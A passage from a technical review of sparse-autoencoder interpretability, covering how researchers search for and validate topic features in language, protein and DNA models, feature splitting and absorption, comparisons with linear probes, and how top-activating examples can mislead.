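1. Give the model a phrase that names the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman".
2. Record which features fire on the last token, and take the five with the highest activations.
3. Have Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of what each of the five fires on.
4. Have a person judge whether an explanation picks out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the feature.

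This is much quicker than comparing two large bodies of text, but it has no control text. A feature could reach the top five because it responds to the grammar of the phrase, and only steps 3 and 4 would catch that.

Another of their prompts, "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", illustrates the danger. Excluding features for the start of the text, the three features with the highest average activation were for wanting to be alone, for "be" in phrases like "want to be", and for the word "alone". They got more useful results from attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a particular next token. It multiplies the feature's activation by how much a small push along the feature's direction changes the model's scores. When they compared the scores for "sad" and "happy", the top two features were for wanting to be alone and for sadness, and the features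 for "be" and "alone" were no longer among the top features.

### Grading specificity at each level of activation

No simple program can recognise text about neuroscience, so Templeton and colleagues used a larger model, Claude 3 Opus. They gave it a label and examples of activating text, and it graded roughly 1,000 activations of each feature.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole passage |
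| 1 | The label relates to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the activating text |
| 2 | The label relates loosely to the activating text, or to the text around it |
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the activating text |

They did this for four features, chosen because their meanings seemed straightforward. Two of them, "brain sciences" and "the Golden Gate Bridge", came from the largest dictionary. Opus rated all the examples at high activations as highly consistent with the labels, but the grades fell at lower activations. The bridge feature's strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included references to similar bridges, other monuments and other San Francisco landmarks.

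Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the decline. The strength of an activation might represent the model's confidence, or the feature might fire weakly on related ideas. The autoencoder might have separated the features imperfectly, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that only low activations reveal. They were not very worried, because strong activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour.

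Weak activations matter in a topic search, though, because they also count as firings. If 95 percent of strong activations and 20 percent of weak ones receive a grade of 3, and weak activations are ten times as common, then only 27 percent of all firings receive that grade. Setting a higher threshold can avoid this problem. Templeton and colleagues report that rounding weak activations down to zero can improve specificity without making the autoencoder's reconstruction much worse.

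A grade of 3 also can't distinguish a feature that responds to a concept from one that responds to a single word. If a feature responded only to the token "neuroscience", "brain sciences" would still perfectly describe the text that activates it.

### Other languages and images

The evidence that a feature responds to more than a particular word is much stronger for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Templeton and colleagues took the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. The Chinese name, 金門大橋, shares no letters with the English one. In all six languages, the bridge feature still had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary.

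All four features also fired on relevant images, although the autoencoders had learned them from text alone. Claude 3 Sonnet can process images, but a photograph of a bridge contains no token for "bridge", so the images test the features on input very different from the original wording. The images are only illustrations, however, and Templeton and colleagues do not report how many relevant images failed to activate each feature or how many irrelevant ones activated it.

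They also tested whether the features affect what the model writes. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had based the label on texts where the feature was active but intervened where it was inactive, so the result supports the label independently. It is weaker evidence about the feature's role in ordinary use, because the feature never reaches such values in normal text.

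### The missing evidence on sensitivity

Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure sensitivity rigorously. They had no unbiased way to generate text about a concept, and they suspected that many features represent something narrower than their examples suggest. They call the six Wikipedia sentences a "basic check" and describe no equivalent for brain sciences. A bridge is an easier case than a field of study, because an article about a bridge will nearly always name it in the first sentence.

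Turner and colleagues later supplied some of the missing evidence, including the passage on nerve fibres that the brain sciences feature missed. The feature's strongest examples, which Templeton and colleagues printed, suggest a reason, because they look like posts from an online forum. One writer enjoys books on neuroscience, another asks whether to study neuroscience or some other field, and a third recommends starting with a book on consciousness.

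These examples count against the idea that the feature tracks the style of scientific papers, but they fit "people talking about brain science as a field of study" at least as well as "the brain". The nerve-fibre passage is about the nervous system, not the field, so a feature for the field could reasonably fail to fire on it. Two short texts would help distinguish these explanations. One is a plain account of how the brain stores memories that names no discipline, and the other is a forum post asking for a good introduction to economics. A feature for the brain should fire only on the first, a feature for book recommendations only on the second, and a feature for talk about brain science on neither.

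### Features near the immunology feature

Templeton and colleagues also looked at the features close to one labelled "immunology" in the dictionary of about 1 million features. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

One group of neighbours concerned people with weakened immune systems. In one direction on the map from that group, the topics changed to particular illnesses such as colds and flu, then to immune responses and the organs involved. In another direction, they changed to small-scale topics such as immunoglobulins (antibodies), then to techniques such as vaccination. A group farther from the rest concerned immunity in legal and social settings.

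A topic search could therefore select any of many features whose labels would all look right. Text about flu patients might select a feature for respiratory illness, and text about antibodies might select one for immunoglobulins. The legal group is close to the medical features, possibly because they share the word "immunity" or an idea of protection, and the map doesn't show which. Any search for immunology should therefore include a passage about a diplomat avoiding prosecution among its control texts.

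Closeness on the map reflects how similar two features' directions are. Features with similar directions can still fire on different passages, so the map is a good source of rival candidates but doesn't show which passages each one fires on.

### Proteins, where experts have labelled every position

Someone has to decide whether each passage of prose is about the topic, but biologists have already recorded much of what individual positions in proteins do. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on all six layers of a small version of the protein language model ESM-2. Each layer has 320 neurons, and each autoencoder has a dictionary of 10,240 features.

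Their labels came from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein records. It marks things such as binding sites and domains, which are sections of the chain with a structure or function of their own. Simon and Zou used 433 of these concepts and matched features to them as follows:

1. Scale each feature's activations so that its maximum across 50,000 proteins is 1.
2. Count the feature as firing when its activation is above a threshold. They tried thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and used whichever gave the highest F1.
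3. Calculate precision by amino acid: of the positions where the feature fires, what share carry the label?
4. Calculate recall by domain: of the labelled domains, in what share does the feature fire at least once?
5. Combine the two into F1, and accept a match only if F1 is above 0.5 on one half of the proteins and again on the other half.

The fourth step is unusual because it calculates recall by counting domains instead of amino acids. For example, one feature fires on two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain and nowhere else. These domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so counting amino acids would give a recall of 0.011 and an F1 of about 0.02. Counting domains raises both to 1.

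| What they searched | Most units matching a concept in any layer | Most concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 2,548 | 143 |
| Neurons | 46 | 15 |
| Autoencoder features, with ESM-2's weights shuffled | 0 | 0 |

The autoencoders matched up to a third of the concepts. The shuffled model still yielded hundreds of features for single types of amino acid, much as Bricken and colleagues found single-token features in their own shuffled model. Features for amino acids can come from the data alone, but in this experiment features for binding sites and domains appeared only when the model had been trained.

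### Why these labels make a stronger test

Someone who labels a feature after reading its strongest examples can choose a label to fit them. Swiss-Prot's curators wrote their labels without knowing about the features, so they could not have tailored the labels to them. The labels also cover positions where a feature does not activate, so researchers can count misses as well as false alarms.

Some features could still match a concept by chance, because 10,240 features, 433 concepts and five thresholds gave Simon and Zou about 22 million combinations to choose from in each layer. Requiring a match to succeed again on another 25,000 proteins removes nearly all chance matches. This second test is weaker evidence that a feature generalises, because the two sets of proteins are halves of one random sample and close relatives of a protein can appear in each.

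The bar for a match is also fairly low. A feature that fires in every labelled domain needs a precision of just over one third to pass, so nearly two thirds of the positions where it fires could lack the label. Simon and Zou describe three features that all count as matches for the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, which are proteins in bacterial membranes. One has an F1 of 0.998 and responds specifically to that type of barrel. The others, at 0.793 and 0.611, respond to barrel shapes in general. If the last one has perfect recall, its precision is about 44 percent.

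### Incomplete labels

Some apparent false alarms result from labels missing from the database. One feature activates on a single position in a short pattern called a Nudix box. Simon and Zou found a protein on which it activated strongly, although Swiss-Prot had no Nudix box label for that protein. Another database, InterPro, did list a Nudix motif for it.

Most false alarms may not turn out this way. In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable check on models that read DNA to find prophages, the DNA of viruses that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's genome. At least two models identified each of 305 regions as a prophage when the reference data did not list it. The researchers reviewed all 305 by hand and classed 22 as likely to be viral and another 92 as possibly viral. Many of the rest were other kinds of mobile DNA that resemble prophages, and a good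 set of controls should include such near misses.

Databases also limit which concepts a researcher can test. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database contained only about 350 motifs as of 2025. Less than 20 percent of the features across ESM-2's layers matched Swiss-Prot concepts. For the rest, Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write descriptions from example proteins, then use them to predict how strongly each feature would activate on new proteins. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. That is a good result, but Claude predicted only a feature's maximum activation on each protein, which is much easier than predicting the positions where the feature activates.

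A more basic problem is that a feature that matches a functional label may be detecting particular amino acids rather than the function. Related proteins tend to keep the same amino acids at the positions that matter most, so a feature that fires on two of those positions could be detecting the letters, just as a feature that seems to represent the deity could be detecting the word "God". Translating the text can help separate word from concept, and the equivalent for proteins would be to test the feature on proteins that do the same job with unrelated sequences. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that ESM-2 uses both generic features and features specific to one protein family, and the family-specific ones would probably fail this test.

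Two experiments go beyond matching features to labels. Simon and Zou took three features that activate on glycine, an amino acid, where it recurs at every third position. When they increased the activation of these features at one glycine, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three places later. Doing the same with features for glycine in general affected only the position they had changed. The three features therefore carry information about the repeating pattern, unlike the general ones, which carry information about the letter. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* examined mutations that lowered the activation of features matched to functional labels. The more positions at which a mutation silenced these features, the more function the protein lost in laboratory measurements, which the method had not used. This is evidence that the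 features track something related to function, though damage to a conserved sequence would also tend to both silence features and reduce function.

### A prophage feature in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a DNA language model whose tokens are single letters. Its training data contained 9 trillion base pairs from all domains of life, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). The interpretability company Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 26 of the smaller version's 32 layers. According to Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, this layer had the most interesting biological features on a first inspection, and the team checked many of them with the same domain-based F1 score as InterPLM. Goodfire wrote that the model had "learned to identify" concepts such as prophages, while the later journal article more cautiously describes its representations as "associated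 with" them.

Evo 2's developers chose the prophage feature because its activation differed most between annotated prophages and the bacterial DNA around them. The feature also fired on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences as a record of past infections. It fired as before when the developers scrambled the spacers, which removed the viral DNA. But the pattern of firing disappeared when they left the spacers intact and replaced each repeat with a different scrambled sequence.

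The developers took this as evidence that the model associates spacers with viruses and hasn't simply memorised viral sequences. That is reasonable, but the experiment also means that the feature responds to layout in this setting. It fires on whatever sits between the repeats, viral or not, much as a text feature might respond to a paper's format instead of its subject.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the same feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. It fired cleanly on the prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or fired in the wrong places. They smoothed and filtered its activations and scored the result with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The feature scored 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's internal activity and about 0.79 for the best specialised tool. The feature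 came close enough to the trained classifier to be a useful detector, but its performance in any one genome was hard to predict from the published examples.

Labels of this kind also suit only concepts that are either present or absent at a given position. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* reports that Evo 2 encodes how closely species are related as distances along a curved surface in its activations. No yes-or-no label corresponds to these distances, and a search for the single feature that best matches such a label would miss most of the structure.

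## When a topic has several features, or none

Ranking features by how well they separate topic text from control text always produces a top feature, even when the topic has no feature of its own. The number of features a topic gets depends partly on the dictionary size chosen by whoever trains the autoencoder.

### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same layer of their one-layer model. The smallest, with 512 features, has a single base64 feature, which seems to fire on every token of base64 text. The dictionary with 4,096 features has three. One fires mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 that encodes ordinary text. The third feature's pattern was not obvious at first, but the team noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. They then decoded the strongest examples for all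 three features and found readable text only in those for the third. The dictionary with 16,384 features has many more base64 features.

This replacement of one broad feature by several narrower ones is called feature splitting. The narrower features also predict different tokens. The digit feature promotes digits much less than the letter feature does, because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, which makes a digit token unlikely to be followed by another.

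Topics split in the same way. In the smallest dictionary, the feature for "the" in mathematical prose promotes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The dictionary with 16,384 features has separate features for "the" in different fields. The machine learning feature promotes "dataset" and "classifier", the one for abstract algebra and topology promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and the one for gravitation and field theory promotes "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". Features can also merge as the dictionary grows, so they don't form a simple tree.

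Bricken and colleagues conjecture that models have clusters of very similar features, and that a small dictionary combines each cluster into a single feature. This would explain why they found so many features for single tokens. A small dictionary has one feature for the token "P" at the start of a word, while a larger one has several, each for "P" in a different context. If the "God" feature would also split in a larger dictionary, as Scott Alexander guessed, then it activates regardless of the word's meaning because of the dictionary's size, not because of the model.

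In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in the dictionary of about 1 million features, two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million.

Splitting means the best single feature in a topic search may cover only part of the topic. Suppose a small dictionary has one religion feature that fires on 90 percent of religious passages, while a larger dictionary has four, each firing on 90 percent of the passages about a different faith. The table shows the share of topic passages each feature would fire on in two searches.

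| Feature | Topic text is 60% Christian, 20% Muslim, 10% Hindu, 10% Buddhist | Topic text is the Gospels |
|---|---|---|
| Christianity | 54% | 90% |
| Islam | 18% | 0% |
| Hinduism | 9% | 0% |
| Buddhism | 9% | 0% |
| Any of the four | 90% | 90% |

A researcher who uses mixed topic text might conclude that the model has only a mediocre religion feature. A researcher who uses the Gospels would find an excellent feature but could easily label it too broadly.

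One way to detect a split is to add features to a k-sparse probe one at a time. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) did this in *A is for Absorption* to recognise a token's first letter, and counted a split whenever another feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, the score for the letter L rose sharply with the second feature because one feature fired on lowercase "l" and the other on uppercase "L". The score for N hardly changed. A second feature could also raise the score by correcting the first one's false positives, so the researcher still has to check what it fires on.

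### Feature absorption

A split like the one for L does little harm, since both features are easy to find and understand. Chanin and colleagues also found a less visible problem, which they named feature absorption. A general feature remains, but it stops firing on particular cases that a narrower feature represents instead.

Their main example comes from an early layer of Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 seems to mean "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. It fires on one S word after another but not on "short", where feature 1085 fires instead. That feature responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word. The training penalty explains why:

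1. "Short" always starts with S, so the model's activations for "short" contain both a direction for the word and a direction for the letter.
2. The autoencoder could describe them with two features. If each is present at strength 1, the activations sum to 2.
3. It could also learn one "short" feature whose direction combines the two. If the original directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the combined feature needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.
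4. Both descriptions rebuild the vector exactly, but the second has a lower penalty. Training therefore favours it, and the "starts with S" feature learns not to fire on "short".

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. They defined four features at right angles to one another and trained an autoencoder with room for exactly four. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. They then changed the data so that the second feature occurred only when the first did. The autoencoder's version of the first feature now fired only when the second was absent, and its version of the second had a direction that combined both. The two features that still occurred independently were unaffected.

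To confirm the explanation in Gemma, the researchers gave the model prompts that asked for a word's first letter and measured how far its score for the right letter exceeded the average for the wrong ones. On "short", ablating feature 1085 lowered this difference far more than ablating any other feature. They then removed the part of feature 1085's direction that matched "starts with S", and ablating what remained had no significant effect. The removed part is about a fifth the size of the main feature's, but feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of information about the letter.

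They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger dictionaries and in those that allow fewer active features. This may be one reason Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts a case only if the main features are completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates.

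### A religion feature with a gap

Absorption arises when a narrow concept always comes with a broader one, which is common among topics. For example, every passage about Sikhism is also about religion. An autoencoder could learn a Sikhism feature that also carries the religion information, and a religion feature that fires on text about every faith except Sikhism.

If 2 percent of the religious text in a test set is about Sikhism, this religion feature would have a sensitivity of 98 percent overall but zero on the text about Sikhism. A researcher who used it to compare how a model treats different faiths could conclude that the model doesn't represent Sikhism as a religion.

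Reading the texts that activate the feature wouldn't reveal the problem. They would all be religious, just as everything that activates feature 6510 might start with S, and they wouldn't include the passages the religion feature misses. The lack of Sikh examples wouldn't look suspicious either, because even if the feature had no gap, a random sample of 20 activating passages would contain none about Sikhism two thirds of the time. The sample would need about 150 passages for a 95 percent chance of including one. It is far easier to collect passages about each faith and measure the feature's sensitivity to each separately.

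If the feature doesn't fire on text about one faith, such as Sikhism, the researcher can fit a direction to labelled text about the other faiths and check whether Sikh text scores highly on it. If it does, the model represents what Sikhism shares with other religions, and the gap comes from the autoencoder. The researcher can then look for a feature that fires on Sikh text and whose direction partly aligns with the fitted one.

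The first-letter results don't show how often topic features have such gaps, because spelling categories have unusually sharp boundaries. *Tree SAE* (2026), which describes an autoencoder designed to learn hierarchies of features, still uses the spelling test to measure both splitting and absorption.

### Missing features

A dictionary may also lack a feature for a topic that the model can describe in detail. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. But when Templeton and colleagues searched the dictionary of 34 million features with short prompts, they found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

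They judged the features' written explanations strictly. A feature described as "mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count as a Feynman feature, but one with "especially Richard Feynman" in the same description would barely qualify. The true figure could be higher than 60 percent, because a borough's feature might have had a poor explanation or ranked just below the five they checked for each prompt.

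To find out which concepts get features, researchers repeated the search for chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 names in each category. They chose names that had few other meanings and varied widely in how often they appeared in the training data. Common names usually had a feature and rare ones usually did not, and the frequency cutoff was similar in all four categories.

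The cutoff also depended on the number of live features. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it didn't fire at all in a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features, which gives roughly these cutoffs:

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live | Frequency at which a concept has an even chance of a feature |
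|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million | Just under once in 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Just under once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | Just under once in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include one for a small religion mentioned once in a billion tokens. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in the autoencoder's training data or in the model's was the one that mattered, because the two were very similar.

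A failed search is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a concept. The model can represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining other features. In Templeton and colleagues' example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. A search for Zoroastrianism might similarly return one feature for religion and another for ancient Persia. The information could also be in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, so up to 35 percent could be unexplained.

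### Topics that no single feature can capture

Some sets of texts can't have a single feature, however large the dictionary. In a ReLU autoencoder, a feature fires on every activation vector on one side of a flat boundary. Let $C$ be the set of vectors that come from topic text and $D$ the set of all the others. Zhang and colleagues prove that one feature can separate them exactly if and only if

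$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing .$$

$\mathrm{Conv}$ is the convex hull, which is a set together with everything between its points, and the bar adds the region's edge. The formula therefore requires the two filled-in regions not to touch.

Suppose, in one dimension, that prayers have the value 1, news reports 2 and works of theology 3. Each feature fires either above some value or below it, so any feature that fires on both prayers and theology also fires on news. Requiring several such features to fire together doesn't exclude news, because each of them fires on it. The solution is to use one feature for prayers and another for theology, and to count a text as religious if either fires.

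### Directions fitted to labelled text

Instead of choosing a direction from a dictionary, a researcher can fit one to the labelled text. The simplest method subtracts the average activation vector for control text from the average for topic text:

$$\mathbf{w} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}^{\,T} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}^{\,C}$$

The topic score of a new activation vector is then its dot product with $\mathbf{w}$. A linear probe also scores text along a single direction, but its direction is the one that best predicts the labels.

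A fitted direction depends heavily on the control text. In the invented two-neuron example, religious text sets the neurons to (3, 4), biology to (4, −3) and code to (−5, 0). With code as the control text, $\mathbf{w}$ is (8, 4). Religion then scores 40 and code −40, but biology scores 20, closer to religion than to code. With equal amounts of biology and code as controls, $\mathbf{w}$ is (3.5, 5.5), and the scores are 32.5 for religion, −2.5 for biology and −17.5 for code. A feature's direction doesn't change with the control text, although the control text might affect which feature is chosen.

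*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features, so each one supposedly had a feature already. GPT-4o-mini wrote passages that contained each concept and, for the test, difficult controls that used related words in a different sense. Each method that needed labelled text received 144 training examples per concept.

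| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model whether the concept is present | 0.929 |
| Best feature, chosen with the labelled text | 0.917 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 0.914 |
| Feature whose label names the concept | 0.695 |

How a feature was chosen made the largest difference. Features chosen by their labels did poorly, but picking the best one with labelled text, as a topic search does, closed most of the gap to the fitted directions. Many of the failures therefore came from the labels, not from a lack of suitable features. Wu and colleagues say that the automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss abstract concepts. All the other results should be read with caution because of the score for word counts, since a method could do well on these passages without representing any concepts.

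Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose mean activations differed most between the yes and no examples, and fitted a probe to them. They compared these probes with five kinds of classifier that used Gemma-2-9B's activations directly.

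To avoid choosing a method that won by luck, they imagined a researcher who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then tests it on new data. Adding the feature probes to this researcher's options slightly lowered the average result. The feature probes did best on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but they didn't reliably repeat that success on the test data. They also gave no overall benefit when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. With deliberately wrong training labels, they did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

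Kantamneni and colleagues describe how they could have reached the opposite conclusion. When they compared the methods using only the last token of each text, the features did best on 2.2 percent of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6 percent when they used each feature's maximum activation over the whole text but still limited the other methods to the last token. It fell to 8.7 percent once they added a probe that learned how much weight to give each token.

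One individual feature reached an AUC of 0.99 at recognising English sentences that contained "living room", but only 0.64 when the team translated the sentences into French. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The best feature for recognising male historical figures fired on references to women, so a search can succeed by finding a feature for the opposite of the topic.

Not every result favoured the fitted directions. One collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical appeared to have many wrong labels. On the sentences that looked mislabelled, a single feature for ungrammatical text did considerably better than logistic regression. An autoencoder is trained without the labels, so it can't learn the labellers' mistakes. The main comparison also used a layer chosen because the other methods worked best there, and some tasks may have a clearer feature in another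 layer.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested a broader concept, harmful intent in users' requests. In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe training classifiers on requests that included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), then testing them on new kinds of jailbreak. Linear probes on the model's full activations performed almost perfectly, and probes on sparse autoencoder features did worse. The researchers had expected a probe that used only a few features to generalise better because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research.

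A fitted direction also separates text with a flat boundary, so it has the same geometric limit as a single feature. If a fitted direction separates a topic well but no feature does, the model's activations contain information about the topic along a direction that the dictionary has not learned.

Goodfire, in *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, objects that evaluations have mostly used clean labels and test data similar to the training data, which may understate how useful features are in practice. This objection is weak against these two studies, because Kantamneni and colleagues tested with wrong labels and translated text, and the DeepMind team tested with new jailbreaks. A more recent paper, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering, which does not change the comparisons on detection.

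### Finding concepts nobody searched for

The best reply to the negative results is that they come from testing features on the wrong task, which is classifying known concepts. *Position* argues that an autoencoder can add little to a classifier when the concept is known, because the rebuilt activations can't contain more information than the originals. But someone has to name a concept before they can fit a direction to it. Nobody would have collected labelled examples of base64 that encodes ordinary text, and Bricken and colleagues discovered that category only because the dictionary had a feature for it.

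*Position* describes a method for finding what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers train an autoencoder on numerical summaries of the headlines, pick the features that predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including asking a language model directly. Unreliable features matter less here than in detection, because once a concept has a name, people or models can label the headlines for it without using the feature.

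Feature splitting can even help with discovery. In another of the paper's examples, a model wrote a rhyming couplet that ended in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. A feature for animals in general would have left that unclear.

One commenter in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, an online discussion of Kantamneni and colleagues' results, says the results matter little to anyone who wants features only for discovery. The commenter also suggests that autoencoders may faithfully capture the model's own categories, which needn't be the ones people want. If so, a researcher could use religious text to study which distinctions the model makes within religion, instead of looking for a single religion feature.

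### Features as parts of a topic

Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that a sparse autoencoder's features are components of themes. A topic model is a statistical method that describes each document as a mixture of topics. For example, a report on stem-cell ethics might be 60 percent biology and 40 percent religion. In the best-known version, Latent Dirichlet Allocation, each topic is a list of words with probabilities. Girrbach and Akata adapt this idea to vectors that summarise whole texts or images, and show that the training objective of a sparse autoencoder follows from the adapted model.

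A simplified model shows why this is possible. Suppose each vector is a mixture of theme directions plus random noise:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\, \mathbf{d}_i + \text{noise}$$

Assume that the noise follows a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension, and that the amounts $f_i$ are never negative, have an average of $\tau$ and become exponentially rarer as they get larger. The most probable amounts for a given vector are then those that minimise

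$$\Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b} - \sum_i f_i\, \mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{\tau} \sum_i f_i .$$

This is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, the same quantity that an autoencoder's training reduces.

Topic modellers routinely choose how many topics to use, so on this view it isn't surprising that religion has one feature in a small dictionary and a dozen in a large one. Girrbach and Akata's method trains an autoencoder once, describes each feature by the words that go with it, and then merges the features into as many topics as the user wants. It produced more coherent topics than strong alternatives on both text and images. A researcher could likewise treat a group of features as representing religion and measure the group's sensitivity to each faith.

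They also conclude that features are themes and not directions for steering a model. Their derivation can't show this for language models, because it concerns summaries of finished texts and images, whereas the features in a topic search come from activations that a model is using to predict the next token. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, so at least some features can be both themes and steering directions.

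## What top-activating examples show about a feature's meaning

A topic search produces the number of a feature, and someone still has to decide what the feature represents. Researchers usually read its top-activating examples, the passages in a dataset on which it fires most strongly, and name it after what they have in common. The full inference has four premises:

1. The strongest examples share a theme.
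2. They would be unlikely to share it if the feature did not represent it.
3. The theme also fits the text on which the feature fires weakly.
4. The theme also fits text from other sources.

Reading the top examples tests only the first premise. The others can fail even when the examples look convincing.

### One BERT neuron, three themes

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) repeated the inference on different kinds of text. They ran BERT, a 2018 Google language model that turns sentences into vectors instead of continuing them, on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the final layer's vector at a marker that BERT adds to its input. Researchers often use this vector as a summary of the sentence.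 They treated each of its 768 coordinates as a neuron.

The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 shared a clear theme within each of the three sources described, but the theme differed from source to source.

| Source | Examples of the strongest sentences |
|---|---|
| Quora questions | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | Historical events, each beginning with a date |
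| Novels | Characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat |

To find out how common this was, the researchers read sets of ten sentences and looked for properties that at least three sentences shared. Two people read each set, knowing which source it came from but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Some of the top-activating sets came from neurons and others from directions chosen at random.

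| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both readers found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four sources, so a typical neuron could have received two or three unrelated labels.

The strongest evidence against the inference comes from random directions. Their top sentences shared a pattern as often as a neuron's did, even though there is no reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept. Finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences therefore gave no evidence that the neuron was more meaningful than a random direction.

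### Where the themes came from

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each source covers only a narrow part of the language. Suppose each sentence had two coordinates and a neuron responded only to the first. Quora questions about songs are at (3, 5) and those about recipes at (1, 5). In novels, sentences about pockets are at (3, −5) and those about the weather at (1, −5). The neuron's strongest examples would be about songs on Quora and pockets in novels, even though the two are far apart on the second coordinate. BERT's real vectors also differ by source, enough for a simple linear classifier to tell the four sources apart with high accuracy.

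This explains why the themes change, but not why they exist. The second proposed cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. If one sentence is extreme along some direction, its close neighbours probably are too, so the top ten may all come from one cluster. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this a local concept. A global concept, by contrast, becomes more common along its direction from any starting point, and a dataset-level concept does so only within one source.

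One test of the role of clusters compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The overlap between the two sets of distances averaged 0.026 when readers had found a pattern and 0.010 when they hadn't. The difference is statistically significant, but both figures are low on a scale from 0 to 1, so clusters may only partly explain the patterns.

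They also found some global directions. For each neuron, they divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single source, this happened for 23 to 30 percent of the pairs of neurons and words, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. It happened in all four sources for only 1.9 percent of pairs, which is still far more than expected by chance. Most trends that held in one source did not hold in all the others.

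The frequency of the word "god" changed steadily along 76 of the 768 neurons, making it one of the 20 tokens with steady trends along the most neurons. A researcher who found one of these neurons could easily call it the God neuron without knowing about the other 75.

The third cause is that people see patterns that aren't there. One reader reported patterns in 56 percent of the directions they examined, and another in 92 percent.

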